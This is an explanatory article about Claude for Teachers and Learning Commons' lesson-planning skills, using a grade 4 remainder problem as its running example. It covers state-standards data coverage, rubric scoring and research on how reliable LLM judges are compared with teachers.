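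The extension goes deeper into remainders without moving to grade 5 work. One story might ask how many boxes of 8 eggs a farmer can fill from 130 eggs (16), and another could ask how many eggs are left over (2). In the van problem, students round up to 17.

A worksheet can easily break the rule by accident. If the first worksheet changed the problem to 24 passengers in vans of 8, students would have no remainder to interpret. If it printed "130 ÷ 8 = ?", it would keep the remainder but remove the first step, so students would no longer be solving a multi-step problem. Both changes would do the thinking for the student, which Learning Commons forbids. A teacher reviewing the package should read the below-grade worksheet first, because a model is most likely to give too much away there.

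Some help has to appear on all three worksheets, and Learning Commons lists sentence frames, vocabulary support and visual representations. Each museum worksheet could include a picture of a van with 8 seats, a short definition of "remainder" and the frame "There are ___ passengers left, so ___".

### Why the task stays the same

Learning Commons designed the rule to prevent a common failure in which an AI model asked to differentiate a lesson simply makes the assignment easier. The student then practises below grade level and gets no closer to the standard. If this happens every week, a child who started the year behind never gets to try the work that classmates are doing.

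Every worksheet includes some help because Learning Commons argues that sentence frames and pictures help all students, and that giving them only to the lowest group stigmatises the help. It says research supports this but doesn't describe the studies. Learning Commons calls the three versions Below, At and Above Grade Level. Those labels could also stigmatise students, so a teacher should make sure that none of them appears on a child's page.

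The skill draws on the work of Carol Ann Tomlinson, an education scholar known for writing about differentiation. The Davidson Institute, which supports gifted students, describes her idea of a tiered lesson as one that teaches a single standard or key concept by several routes. The routes can depend on students' interests or preferred ways of learning as well as their readiness. The number of tiers can vary, although three is common. Claude's version is more rigid, with three tiers sorted by level. If almost everyone in a class is at grade level, the teacher might need only two worksheets and may do better to ask for two.

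Educators disagree about how far to separate students by level. ASCD's *Elevating Elementary Math Instruction* (2024) argues that advanced learners need high-level work matched to their readiness. It opens with Andrew, an advanced grade 4 student who slumps in his seat because he has to repeat maths facts he already knows. On this view, giving everyone the same task can hold some children back. The extension in the third worksheet partly answers this objection, but a student like Andrew might still have to work through the museum problem before reaching anything new.

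The opposite concern is that sorting becomes permanent. A child who gets the "below" worksheet in September may still be getting it in May, because both the teacher and the child expect it. Keeping the standard the same limits the damage, since the child still sees grade-level problems, but a student who is always given a finished diagram may never learn to draw one.

The rule also has a practical limit, because some grade 4 students can't yet multiply 5 by 25 reliably, and a diagram of five classes won't teach them how. The skill chooses support using the Knowledge Graph's data on earlier standards, which should help it find such gaps. But a student who is two years behind will probably need separate teaching on multiplication as well as a supported version of the museum problem.

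At the launch, Anthropic pointed to research on differentiation, a broad practice in which a skilled teacher changes the groups, pace and explanations during a lesson. Three printed worksheets are a small part of that practice, so the research can't establish that the worksheets alone help students.

Sorting the students is still the teacher's job, and Learning Commons warns against using its skills for placement decisions without human review. The teacher should sort them again for each topic, because a child who needs the diagram for vans may not need one for fractions.

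### The later skills

Besides the two skills added in August, Learning Commons has published a fifth, for correcting existing plans.

| Skill | What the teacher starts with | What Claude produces | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | A topic or standard and a grade | A plan, student materials and an observation template | Claude for Teachers since 14 July 2026 |
| Differentiation | An existing lesson | A teacher's plan and three worksheets | Claude for Teachers since 14 July 2026 |
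| Lesson preparation | An existing lesson | A conversation and, if wanted, a short note | Claude for Teachers since 28 August 2026 |
| Check for understanding | A maths standard or topic | One to three questions and a teacher's guide | Claude for Teachers since 28 August 2026 |
| Fixing lesson plans | An existing plan | A corrected plan and a report on the changes | Published openly; not in Anthropic's July or August announcements |

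Lesson preparation is the most unusual of these because its main product is a conversation. According to Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Prep*, Claude shows the teacher one short piece of sample student work at a time and waits for the teacher's interpretation before giving its own. Some samples are correct and others are nearly correct. For the museum lesson, Claude might show a solution that ends in 16 vans and ask what the student understood. A teacher who notices that the student forgot to count the five teachers has practised a judgement they will need in class.

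The skill also guards against jumping to conclusions about individual children. If a teacher says that a student "just doesn't get division", Claude should avoid confirming or building on that theory. This seems wise, since Claude has only the teacher's description to go on.

A teacher can get a check for understanding by asking for an exit ticket. Each check covers one learning component of a standard. The wrong answers should come from errors students are known to make, and the teacher's guide explains what each answer reveals and what to do next. Learning Commons refined the skill for writing these checks with feedback from Student Achievement Partners, a US education nonprofit. Learning Commons' *K-12 Check for Understanding* bans words such as "weak", "behind" and "struggling", and tells Claude to instead describe exactly what the student did.

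The museum problem would make a poor check because two different mistakes lead to 16. If each class brings three adults instead of one, there are 140 passengers, and 140 ÷ 8 is 17 remainder 4, so the right answer is 18 vans. A student who drops the remainder answers 17, and one who forgets the adults but rounds up answers 16. The teacher can then tell the two mistakes apart from the answers alone. Any question Claude writes is worth testing by working through the likely mistakes to see whether they give different answers.

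The skill for fixing plans could be useful to teachers who have years of their own lessons on file. According to Learning Commons, it compares a lesson with the standards the lesson cites, then returns the whole lesson, corrected, with a report that explains each problem. For example, an old lesson on remainders labelled 4.OA.A.3 might contain only one-step problems, when the standard calls for multistep ones. The skill can't help much if the teacher cited the wrong standard, unless Claude notices the mismatch.

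Learning Commons lists this skill and the other four in its public catalogue. Other developers can use all five, and the skills don't depend on Claude. A teacher with some technical confidence can install them in Claude Code, which comes with a Claude for Teachers account, or in a rival coding tool. Teachers outside the United States can also use the skills this way, but they would have to connect the Knowledge Graph themselves with a key from Learning Commons, and licences restrict some of its data.

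### Scheduled tasks

Claude can also draft plans without a new request each day. This is a feature of Cowork, part of Claude for Teachers, rather than a separate teaching skill. Anthropic still labelled Cowork a research preview in July. Besides the daily review of exit tickets, Anthropic suggests using Cowork for longer jobs, such as making slides, student packets and exit tickets for a lesson and saving them as files.

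Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers in action* shows a routine that an elementary school teacher sets up with one spoken instruction. At four o'clock every school day, Claude reads that day's lesson from a TeachFX recording, comments on what worked and what to adjust, and drafts the next day's plan with support for students learning English. A recording may contain students' names and voices, so most teachers would need their district's approval before copying the routine.

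Claude can ask the teacher questions in a conversation, but when it writes a scheduled draft at four o'clock, the teacher may be driving home. If Claude needs to know whether tomorrow's period is shorter or whether the class finished the worksheet, it has to guess or leave a gap. The standing instruction should therefore include the grade, state, curriculum and usual length of the lesson, and the teacher needs to set aside time to read the draft before class. For the museum lesson, the teacher would solve the problems, check the wording of the standard and make sure the discussion of 16 and 17 vans is still there.

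## What alignment means in each subject and state

The museum lesson shows Claude for Teachers at close to its best, because Learning Commons has more data on grade 4 maths than on most other parts of the school curriculum. For a grade 8 history lesson, Claude can look up little more than the wording of the state's standard. Both plans would count as "aligned with state standards", so it matters which parts of a plan come from the database and which Claude has to work out itself.

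### What Claude can look up

The Knowledge Graph has six query tools, according to Learning Commons. Claude can use them separately or in sequence. For the museum lesson, it would start with the text of 4.OA.A.3.

The tool for standards returns the official wording, the grade and an identifier that Claude needs for most other queries. The public version used to require the standard's code, but since autumn 2026 Claude can also search by keyword. Searching for "remainder" doesn't show which standard the teacher means, because the word appears in both 4.OA.A.3 and 4.NBT.B.6. Claude also has to name the state, or the tool searches the Common Core.

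With the identifier, Claude can request the standard's learning components. The maths components come from Achievement Network, an education nonprofit. Its teacher guide, *Pitfalls to avoid when teaching 4.OA.A.3* (2023), suggests what Claude is likely to receive. The guide treats interpreting remainders and practising all four operations as separate parts of the standard. It also calls for problems with three or more steps, and the museum problem has three.

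A third tool finds the standards that come before or after a given one. Learning Commons suggests that a California teacher use it to ask which earlier standards to revisit with a student struggling with 4.OA.A.3. The obvious answer is 3.OA.D.8, the grade 3 standard on two-step word problems, but experts differ on which others to include. Achievement Network adds grade 3 standards on rounding, measurement and graphs. *Multi-Digit Division*, from the curriculum publisher Fishtank Learning, also lists 3.OA.D.8 as a foundation for a lesson on 4.OA.A.3, but the other two standards it lists are from grade 4. A list of prerequisites from the Knowledge Graph is therefore one reasonable answer among several.

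Claude can also search for published lessons by standard, title or position, such as "Grade 6, Unit 1, Lesson 19". For 4.OA.A.3, it should find lessons from Illustrative Mathematics. In November 2026, Learning Commons added the standards each lesson addresses to the search results. This should help Claude tell a lesson about remainders from one that only touches on them.

Once Claude has found a lesson, it can fetch the teacher's materials, including the purpose of each activity, sample student answers and a script for the closing discussion. The tool doesn't supply student pages or assessments, so if Claude bases the museum lesson on one from Illustrative Mathematics, it still writes the worksheet itself.

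The last tool returns common misconceptions. It uses the notes on student thinking in Illustrative Mathematics, and uses a dataset from Eedi only if those notes don't cover the standard. Learning Commons warns that the Eedi matches are approximate and need checking. The Eedi entries also describe the mistake but not how the teacher should respond, so Claude has to write that part.

Good entries on remainders are specific. CPALMS, Florida's official site for standards and teaching resources, describes one student who answers "5r2 vans" without seeing that the last two passengers need another van, and another who thinks "r2" means two more vans. A teacher can compare Claude's list with examples like these.

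Only some Claude users get all six tools. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Learning Commons*, the public page for the connector, listed only the tools for standards, components and progressions. The other three use restricted data, so they presumably appear only in verified teachers' accounts.

### Coverage by subject

This is what the Knowledge Graph covered in mid-November 2026:

| What Claude can look up | Maths | English | Science | Social studies |
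|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the standard | All 50 states | All 50 states | All 50 states | All 50 states |
| Learning components | K-12, 47 states | K-2, 11 states | None | None |
| Standards before and after | K-12, through the Common Core | None | None | None |
| Published lessons | Illustrative Mathematics | None | OpenSciEd | None |
| Teacher's materials for a lesson | Illustrative Mathematics | None | Unclear | None |
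| Misconceptions | Illustrative Mathematics, then Eedi | None | None | None |

The figure of 47 states combines two sources. Learning Commons' *Math learning components* listed 42 states in June 2026, and Learning Commons has since added Alaska, Arizona, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Virginia. Indiana, Minnesota and Nebraska are not covered. Even in the states it covers, Learning Commons leaves out some topics on purpose, such as calculus and the financial literacy standards in Texas.

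English has much less coverage. Learning Commons wrote the English components itself and released them in May 2026. Its *Learning Components* gives the kindergarten example of identifying the front cover of a book. A grade 3 teacher working on the main idea of a text gets no components. Learning Commons plans to add more grades but gives no dates.

These gaps make one sentence in the launch post misleading. Anthropic wrote that Claude has access to the standards of all 50 states and, "beneath each standard, the smaller learning competencies it's built from", along with the order in which students usually learn them. Learning components exist for 16 of the 52 combinations of subject and grade (four subjects, kindergarten to grade 12), and progressions exist for 13. The sentence is broadly true of maths but false for science, social studies and most of English.

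Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said at the launch that the link to curricula and state standards "might be the aspect that makes the most difference". That is plausible for maths teachers, but history teachers get something much closer to ordinary Claude with the state's standards added.

Learning Commons' pages are inconsistent about OpenSciEd. An older roadmap listed it as still to come, and in September 2026 the overview named only Illustrative Mathematics under curriculum. According to the newest documentation, Learning Commons added OpenSciEd for developers in autumn 2026, provided their organisations have permission to use it. It is less clear what teachers had in July, when Anthropic already named OpenSciEd as part of the product. Anthropic may have had access before other developers did.

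Claude can search for lessons by a state's standard only if that standard has an exact equivalent in the Common Core, which covers maths and English. For science, Claude would probably have to search by a multi-state science standard or by the lesson's title. A teacher who already knows which OpenSciEd lesson they want can help Claude find it by naming it.

### When states word a standard differently

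State standards can share a code but have different requirements. Arizona also uses the code 4.OA.A.3. Its version, as reproduced on the page *4.OA.A.3* by the maths tutoring company Goblins, adds that students should understand the remainder as a fraction of the divisor. In the museum problem, the 2 passengers left over would fill 2/8, or a quarter, of a van. Arizona's version also omits the sentence about checking answers by estimation.

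If Claude doesn't specify Arizona, the tool returns the Common Core text. The plan would then show the right code above the wrong standard, and the lesson would probably leave out the fraction. A teacher who checks only the code would miss the error.

Alabama's version is easier to tell apart. It has its own code and, according to Alabama Learning Exchange's *MA19.4.3*, requires students to "determine and justify" solutions to multi-step problems. States can also move a skill to another grade, which Learning Commons' *Cross-state comparison* gives as a reason material written for one state can go wrong in another.

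Learning Commons deals with these differences by comparing learning components. According to its *Standards Crosswalks*, it links a state's maths standard to a Common Core standard only if the two share at least one component. It scores the overlap by dividing the number of shared components by the number of distinct components across both standards. The result, called a Jaccard score, runs from 0 to 1.

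For example, one Texas standard has two components, and the related Common Core standard has five, including both of the Texas ones. The score is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, whichever standard a teacher starts from. But a lesson that covers the whole Common Core standard also covers the Texas one, while a lesson that covers only the Texas standard leaves out three of the five Common Core components.

The Texas standard on remainders, 4.4.H, requires students to solve "one- and two-step problems involving multiplication and division, including interpreting remainders", according to Goblins' *4.4.H*. The museum problem goes beyond this standard because it has three steps and includes addition. Texas covers some of the other skills elsewhere, but a lesson on 4.4.H could use a shorter problem: five groups of 26 people are going to a museum in vans that hold 8 each. Students multiply to get 130, divide by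 8 and decide what to do with the last two people.

For that lesson, Claude can look up the Texas wording and probably its components. It can also request earlier standards, but the progressions run through the Common Core. The tool marks each result as an exact or partial match. Claude can't search for published lessons by 4.4.H, because the Common Core has no exact equivalent. It could search by 4.OA.A.3 instead, but it would have to decide for itself which parts of an Illustrative Mathematics lesson suit a Texas class.

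Learning Commons can't link the Indiana, Minnesota and Nebraska standards to the Common Core because it has no components for them. Claude therefore can't get from a Minnesota maths standard to the standards before it or to a published lesson. It has to guess the nearest Common Core standard and start from there.

Gaps also exist in states that follow the Common Core closely. In *k12-lesson-toolkit-for-claude-code*, the outside developer woodfordintegrations-collab counted the links in the public data around August 2026 and found that only 525 of California's 1,467 maths standards led to a published lesson. Learning Commons has since added California links, and the count may not match what Claude sees in a teacher's account. Still, the count is a good reason not to assume that a state's standard leads to a lesson just because both are in the database.

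The same problem occurs temporarily when states revise their standards. When Learning Commons loaded new versions of several states' standards in August 2026, the components were still attached to the old versions, according to its *Release notes* (2026). It has since updated the components for some states. Teachers in states that recently changed their standards should check which year's version the plan quotes.

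### A grade 8 history lesson

Suppose a grade 8 teacher asks for a lesson on why Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War, ended. Claude can look up and quote the state's social studies standard, but the Knowledge Graph has no components, progressions, misconceptions or published lessons for that standard.

Claude still has the planning skill's instructions for social studies, but it has to supply the content from general knowledge. It must decide what students need to know first, which is hard because one state may teach the Civil War earlier the same year and another may have taught it in grade 5. It must choose the sources. It must also predict likely mistakes, such as thinking that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also gave Black men the vote. (The Fifteenth did that.)

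Claude may do all this well, since its training data covers a great deal of American history, but no database supports those choices. The time a teacher saves by not checking the standard's wording is better spent checking that each source exists, that the quotations are accurate and that the class has covered the background.

The finished plan may not show this. According to woodfordintegrations-collab's description of the skills, Claude adds the footer about a missing Knowledge Graph only if the tools are unavailable, and they are available in a verified account. The Reconstruction lesson would presumably have no footer, even though Claude took only the standard from the database.

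A better check is to ask Claude to mark which parts of the plan came from Learning Commons and which it wrote itself. Its answer could be wrong, so it helps to compare it with the record of the queries, if the conversation shows one. In the history lesson, the teacher should doubt any prerequisite or misconception that Claude credits to the Knowledge Graph.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Calling a lesson plan aligned can mean that it cites the right standard, that its tasks teach the standard, or that it fits the school's curriculum. A plan can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

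The Knowledge Graph helps most with **citing the right standard**. Learning Commons' *Claude for Teachers Agent Skills* also describes a check that fails any plan that shortens or paraphrases the standard. Claude could still pick the wrong standard, the wrong state or an old version.

**Teaching the standard** is harder to judge. The van problem from the exit ticket tests whether students can interpret a remainder, but it takes only one step, and 4.OA.A.3 calls for multistep problems. A worksheet of ten such problems could include the standard's exact wording and still not teach it.

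Longer problems aren't enough either. For this standard, Achievement Network mainly warns that students start calculating before they have made sense of the story. If every problem on the worksheet is about vans, students can get full marks by learning to round up, without interpreting anything.

Achieve the Core's *4.OA.A.3 NWEA 1*, a sample test question, is about packing 148 eggs in cartons of 6. As with the three stories on the above-grade museum worksheet, a teacher could ask for any of three answers: the number of cartons needed (25), the number filled (24) or the number of eggs left over (4). A student who always rounds up would get the last two wrong. A teacher can check a draft for this kind of variety by solving the problems and seeing whether one trick answers them all.

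The Knowledge Graph helps Claude somewhat here, at least in maths, because the components list the skills that the tasks should cover. But it can't show whether a particular worksheet makes students use those skills, which depends on how well Claude writes the tasks and on the teacher who reads them.

**Fitting the curriculum** means that the lesson picks up where the last one ended. Learning Commons' *Curriculum alignment* acknowledges that a standards-aligned lesson can easily fail to do this, and gives the example of a fractions worksheet that is technically correct but doesn't use the diagram, vocabulary or order that the curriculum has already established.

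Claude can look up that kind of detail only for Illustrative Mathematics and, probably to a lesser extent, OpenSciEd. In Fishtank Learning's lesson on 4.OA.A.3, for example, students write equations with a letter for the unknown, and the lesson refers teachers back to lesson 12 for advice on how to do this. Claude could write a new lesson on the same standard without knowing about lesson 12, and might introduce the letter as if students had never seen one. A teacher using Fishtank can avoid this by telling Claude how the class writes its equations.

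Even a class that uses Illustrative Mathematics may be two weeks behind the published schedule. The database shows lesson 9's place in the sequence, but only the teacher knows that the class skipped lesson 8. In daily planning, teachers probably notice fit with the curriculum before any other kind of alignment, and it is the kind for which Claude depends most on what they write in the request.

### Does the database beat a good prompt?

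Dylan Kane objected to the launch, arguing that knowing a standard matters less than knowing how it builds on earlier work and breaks into smaller parts. In one sense, this is an argument for the Knowledge Graph, because its progressions show how standards build on earlier work and its learning components break them into smaller parts. Sandra Liu Huang made roughly this argument when she contrasted AI that is "guessing" with AI that knows. She also told Langreo that it is hard for one teacher to keep all those connections straight for every student.

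Her reply works best for someone like Kane, because Learning Commons has components and progressions for his subject, grades and state. It doesn't work for a grade 8 history teacher or a grade 5 English teacher, because the database has their standards but not the connections. For those teachers, Kane's criticism of tools that include only the standard applies almost in full.

Huang's answer doesn't address Kane's other point, that a well-prompted model already handles these connections. Standards such as 4.OA.A.3 have been public for years, and a strong model can probably identify two-step problems as the earlier skill without looking anything up. If so, the database adds less than the contrast between guessing and knowing suggests. It would matter most for teachers who write short requests, and for states whose standards differ from the Common Core in ways a model may not recall.

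The Knowledge Graph has contained errors. Until autumn 2026, it attached two grade 7 components about slicing three-dimensional figures to 7.G.B.5, which is about angles, instead of 7.G.A.3. For about five weeks, from late May to early July 2026, it was also missing links between Texas and Common Core maths standards that Learning Commons had removed by mistake. A model that relied on the data would have repeated these errors as fact. Still, a database has an advantage over a model's memory, because Learning Commons can trace each link to its source and correct it once for everyone.

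Benjamin Riley raised a different objection in the post republished by NEPC: no public school teacher needs a network connecting 50 states' standards, because only their own state's matter. He is right that teachers need to read only their own state's standards, but a maths teacher in Alabama benefits from the network without seeing it, because Claude can reach the progressions only through the link to the Common Core.

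Riley also worried that the project would introduce national standards indirectly, after years of political conflict over the Common Core. The worry has some basis, because all 757 progression links that woodfordintegrations-collab found in the public data run between Common Core maths standards. When Claude looks up what should come before a lesson in Texas, which never adopted the Common Core, the answer comes from the Common Core's sequence. The state's own wording still appears at the top of the plan, and Texas teachers can ignore the suggested order, but they may not know that it came from the Common Core.

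Neither Anthropic nor Learning Commons appears to have published a test showing how much the database helps. Huang cited internal research without giving figures. Learning Commons' post on the skills explains how it scores lesson plans but doesn't compare scores with and without the Knowledge Graph. In a fair test, the same model would write plans from the same requests with the same planning skill, using the database for half of them, and teachers would judge the plans without knowing which ones used it. To answer Kane, the test would also need plans the model wrote without the database from an experienced teacher's prompts.

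A teacher can run a small test of the Learning Commons connector by asking Claude for the same lesson with it on and with it off, then comparing the standard's wording, the earlier skills and the misconceptions in each plan. One pair of plans won't prove much, because Claude's answers vary between attempts. But if the two plans for a grade 4 maths lesson are still hard to tell apart after several tries, the connector's database isn't adding much for that teacher.

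## Scoring a draft with the published rubrics

Each Learning Commons skill comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring what Claude produces. The rubrics set out what Learning Commons thinks makes one version of a lesson better than another, which is hard to judge without agreed criteria. Any teacher or coach can use the rubrics for free.

### How the developers test the skills

Learning Commons' *Skills that bring expert pedagogy into AI systems* describes the process as a cycle. The team studies how AI models handle a teaching task, works with educators and learning scientists to define a good result, scores the skill's output, and revises the instructions where scores are low.

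The criteria for lesson plans fall into four groups:

- **Pedagogy** covers the design of the lesson, including its link to the standard, its discussion activities and its attention to where students will struggle.
- **Rigour** covers whether the work stays at grade level.
- **Output and formatting** covers the documents themselves, such as their length and whether teacher and student pages are separate.
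- **Model scaffolding** covers Claude's conduct in the chat, such as whether it asks for missing information and offers useful next steps.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, marks each criterion pass or fail. The team then compares the results with a baseline, a stored set of earlier scores. The comparison should show whether a new instruction improves the worksheets but makes the teacher's plan worse.

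The exact-words criterion, in the pedagogy group, fails a plan that shortens or paraphrases the standard. Learning Commons also fails a plan that quotes the standard correctly at the top but rewords it later. For example, "4.OA.A.3: solve word problems with remainders" would fail because it leaves out the multistep problems, the equations and the estimates. A lesson written from that summary could easily leave them out too.

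Other criteria depend on the subject. The examples of failure in this table are invented:

| Subject | What the criterion requires | A plan that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Problems cover the standard's full range of structures and numbers | Every remainder problem takes one step |
| English, K-2 | No three-cueing | A worksheet tells children to guess a word from the picture |
| Science | All three dimensions of the Next Generation Science Standards appear as labelled targets | The plan lists facts about evaporation but no scientific practice, such as analysing data |
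| Social studies | Questions move from understanding a source to asking where it came from, checking it against others and building an argument | Every question asks what the speaker said |

The three science dimensions are core ideas, scientific practices and concepts that apply across the sciences, such as cause and effect.

### Scoring the remainder lesson

To score the museum lesson, a teacher or coach needs the finished documents, Claude's final chat message and two rubric files. Learning Commons says to apply `shared.csv`, which holds the criteria for all lesson plans, and then the file for the subject, here `math.csv`. Both open in a spreadsheet. The three differentiated worksheets have their own rubric.

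Each row of a file describes one criterion and what a pass requires. Some rows also give a condition for when the criterion applies. A criterion marked "K-5" applies to a grade 4 lesson, while one marked "ELA-Gr8+" applies only to English from grade 8. Learning Commons tells scorers to skip a criterion whose condition isn't met rather than fail the lesson on it. If 3 of a rubric's 25 criteria don't apply and the lesson passes 20, its score is 20 out of 22 (91%) rather than 20 out of 25 (80%).

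The scorer can go through the rows by hand or give the job to an AI model. Learning Commons' *Evaluating outputs* supplies a prompt for the second option, with three main rules:

- The judge scores model scaffolding from the chat message and everything else from the documents.
- The content must actually be in the documents. Claude can't earn a pass by announcing in the chat that the worksheet has a reflection question.
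- A criterion that the plan only partly meets is a fail.

The judge must also explain each verdict in one sentence.

The judge receives the documents, the chat message and the rubric, but not the official text of the standard. It may have to rely on memory to decide whether the plan quotes the standard exactly, and it could pass an outdated or slightly altered version. A teacher can fix this by pasting the text from the state's website into the prompt.

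Here is how part of the scoring might look for an invented draft of the museum lesson. The criteria are shortened from Learning Commons' descriptions:

| Group | Criterion | What the draft contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogy | Quotes the standard exactly | The full text of 4.OA.A.3, with the same wording throughout | Pass |
| Pedagogy | Covers the standard's full range | Problems that multiply, add and divide, and always round up | Fail |
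| Pedagogy | Explains likely difficulties and how to respond | An entry on students who answer "16 vans" | Pass |
| Rigour | Asks students to explain or evaluate reasoning | "Leo says they need 16 vans. What would you tell him?" | Pass |
| Output | Says which parts are essential and why | A label that says "Do not cut" on the discussion, without a reason | Fail |
| Model scaffolding | Offers useful next steps | An offer to make worksheets at three levels | Pass |

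The missing reason takes one sentence to add. It takes more thought to fix the other failure, which is that 4.OA.A.3 covers all four operations and the draft has no subtraction. It would help to add a problem in which a baker makes 150 rolls, sells 20 and packs the rest in bags of 8, and students work out how many bags are full. They subtract to get 130, divide by 8 and this time round down to 16.

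The teacher could also leave the lesson as it is, because the class did subtraction problems on Tuesday and one lesson doesn't have to cover a whole standard. A failed criterion is a reason to look at that part of the plan again. Learning Commons warns that failing a rigour criterion doesn't make a lesson bad.

A coach who has only the printed documents can't score Claude's conduct in the chat, so they should leave that group out. The rubric for the newer check-for-understanding skill has a fifth group, which Learning Commons uses to score whether Claude used the Knowledge Graph. The lesson plan rubrics have no separate group for this.

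### Checks that need the teacher

Some of the most useful checks depend on things a rubric doesn't contain. The first is to solve every problem as a student would. An AI judge can often check the arithmetic, but a teacher who works through the museum problem may notice that it leaves out who drives the vans. If the five teachers drive, only the 125 students are passengers. They need 16 vans, so the answer treated as a mistake in the discussion would be correct. Adding "each van has its own driver" to the problem fixes this.

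A teacher can also compare the plan with last week's lesson. The class has already seen a van problem with 243 passengers on an exit ticket. Students who remember that the answer was "one more van" could get the museum problem right without thinking about the remainder. The earlier lesson also shows which notation and vocabulary students already know.

The teacher also has to confirm the choice of standard, because a lesson that quotes the wrong one word for word would still pass the exact-words criterion. The teacher has to check the timing too, because a judge can confirm that the plan gives the discussion 12 minutes but can't account for the five minutes this class needs to settle after lunch.

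### How a high total can hide a fault

In an invented example, a coach scores 20 plans on 25 criteria, all of which apply to every plan. Eight plans fail the criterion on covering the standard's full range, and all 20 pass the other 24 criteria.

The coach has made 20 × 25 = 500 judgements, and 492 of them (98.4%) are passes. But only 12 of the 20 plans (60%) passed the one weak criterion. Eight classes would have practised less than the standard requires, and this is hard to see from the total. Adding more easy criteria would raise the total without improving any lesson.

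This is why Learning Commons advises developers to track the pass rate for each criterion over a set of requests. A coach can do the same in a spreadsheet, with a row for each plan and a column for each criterion. If the 20 plans were a random sample, a 60% pass rate means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Twenty plans are enough to show a problem but too few to tell whether a new prompt has raised the rate from 60% to 70%.

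### When the judge makes mistakes

Those figures assume that every verdict is correct. In another invented example, a judge scores 100 plans, 20 of which have a serious fault. It catches 70% of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Faulty plans | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The judge passes 82% of the plans, and 80% are actually sound. These figures are close only because the judge's mistakes partly cancel out. Of the 82 plans that passed, 6 (about 1 in 14) are faulty, and a teacher who reads only the flagged plans will miss them.

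False alarms become a bigger problem when faults are rare. If the same judge scores 1,000 plans and 20 are faulty, it catches 14 of those but also flags 49 of the 980 sound plans. Fewer than a quarter of its 63 flags are right.

MagicSchool, whose teaching tools connect to Claude for Teachers, ran into an extreme version of this problem with the LLM judges it uses to check its products' output, including lesson plans. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks over six months. A second AI model re-examined the flags and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could have been wrong too, but when the company itself reviewed a smaller set of test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were real failures.

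The team then ran most judges several times and counted a failure only if every run agreed. It also chose the judge model separately for each criterion and rewrote many of the rubrics to let borderline cases pass. On the same test cases, the judges then raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real. They also caught all 570 examples that the team had designed to be obviously bad, though this doesn't show how many subtle faults they would miss.

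Learning Commons' rule is that a partly met criterion fails, while MagicSchool's rubrics now lean toward leniency. Leniency makes sense for a company that checks millions of messages and can't investigate thousands of false alarms. But a teacher checking tomorrow's lesson can dismiss a wrong flag in a minute, so the stricter rule is the better fit there, because a fault that the judge misses does more harm than a false alarm.

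Rohlfs and colleagues also report that the pass rate for factual accuracy fell one day from 97% to 11% because a supplier had updated the judge model, although the products had not become less accurate. Anyone who compares scores over time should therefore record which model judged the plans, and rescore some old plans whenever that model changes.

### How well judges agree with teachers

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its scores with those of teachers or other experts. The percentage of matching scores can be misleading, because two people who give nearly every lesson top marks will usually agree whether or not they read carefully. Many studies therefore report a statistic called kappa:

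κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded UK body that makes lesson materials, tested GPT-4o as the judge for its AI lesson planner. In *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024), teachers and the judge rated the wrong answers in 311 multiple-choice questions from 1 to 5 for how hard they were to tell from the right one. Agreement between the judge and the teachers was only 0.17 on a version of kappa that treats near misses as less serious. It rose to 0.32 after the team rewrote the judge's instructions using the teachers' reasons for their ratings. The team tested the new instructions on the same questions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The judge gave a lower score than the teachers on 75% of the questions before the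 change and 62% after it.

Two studies by largely the same researchers looked at science materials using a US rubric called EQuIP. In the first, *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three AI models scored 12 units from 0 to 3 on nine criteria. Two experts then reviewed each score. On average, they agreed with 87% of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84% from GPT-4o and 37% from Claude Sonnet 4.

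This doesn't make Gemini the best judge, because the researchers deliberately chose high-quality units. Gemini gave them an average of 2.96 out of 3, and a judge that gave full marks to everything would probably have done well too. Claude was much harsher, with an average of 2.18. The test included so few weak lessons that it is hard to know which model would have caught one. The experts did agree with 82% of Claude's written reasons, so a judge's explanation may be more useful to a teacher than its score.

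The second study, *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), tested smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 273 science lessons. The best model without extra training reached a kappa of 0.16, and training it on some of the scored lessons raised this to 0.26. Another model matched the experts' scores 54% of the time but had a kappa of 0, apparently because it kept giving the most common score.

All these models are older than the ones teachers use now, and newer models may agree with experts more often. The studies also used scales with several points, and a narrow pass-or-fail criterion may be easier to judge. None of the studies tested Learning Commons' rubrics.

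### How far experts agree with each other

Even a better model couldn't match every expert score, because the experts often disagree with each other. In *Judging the Judges*, kappa between the two experts was about 0.29 for physical science and just under 0.5 for life and earth science. They disagreed most over a grade 3 lesson in which students build sculptures that balance on a point. One gave it a 3 because students predict, test and revise their ideas. The other gave it a 1 and thought it could pass for arts and crafts, since nothing prompted students to use ideas such as force. The experts disagreed about what a science lesson should do, and neither made a careless mistake.

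Teachers agreed even less in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), where 20 US maths and science teachers rated activities written by three AI systems. Kappa for the whole rubric was −0.016, slightly worse than chance. Teachers of different subjects may have rated different activities, which would make agreement look lower than it was. The LLM judge gave every activity full marks for alignment with its objectives. The teachers' written comments were more informative than either set of scores. Teachers pointed out handouts that needed heavy editing and timings that seemed far off.

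Agreement can improve when people discuss what the criteria mean. In SciEval, two trained researchers scored 29 lessons with the help of official reviews. They agreed on 61% of the scores, but chance would have produced about 49%, so kappa was 0.23. After two meetings to settle disagreements and write shared rules, they scored the same lessons again and kappa rose to 0.72. Some of that gain probably came from having discussed those lessons, but agreement stayed high on others they scored later.

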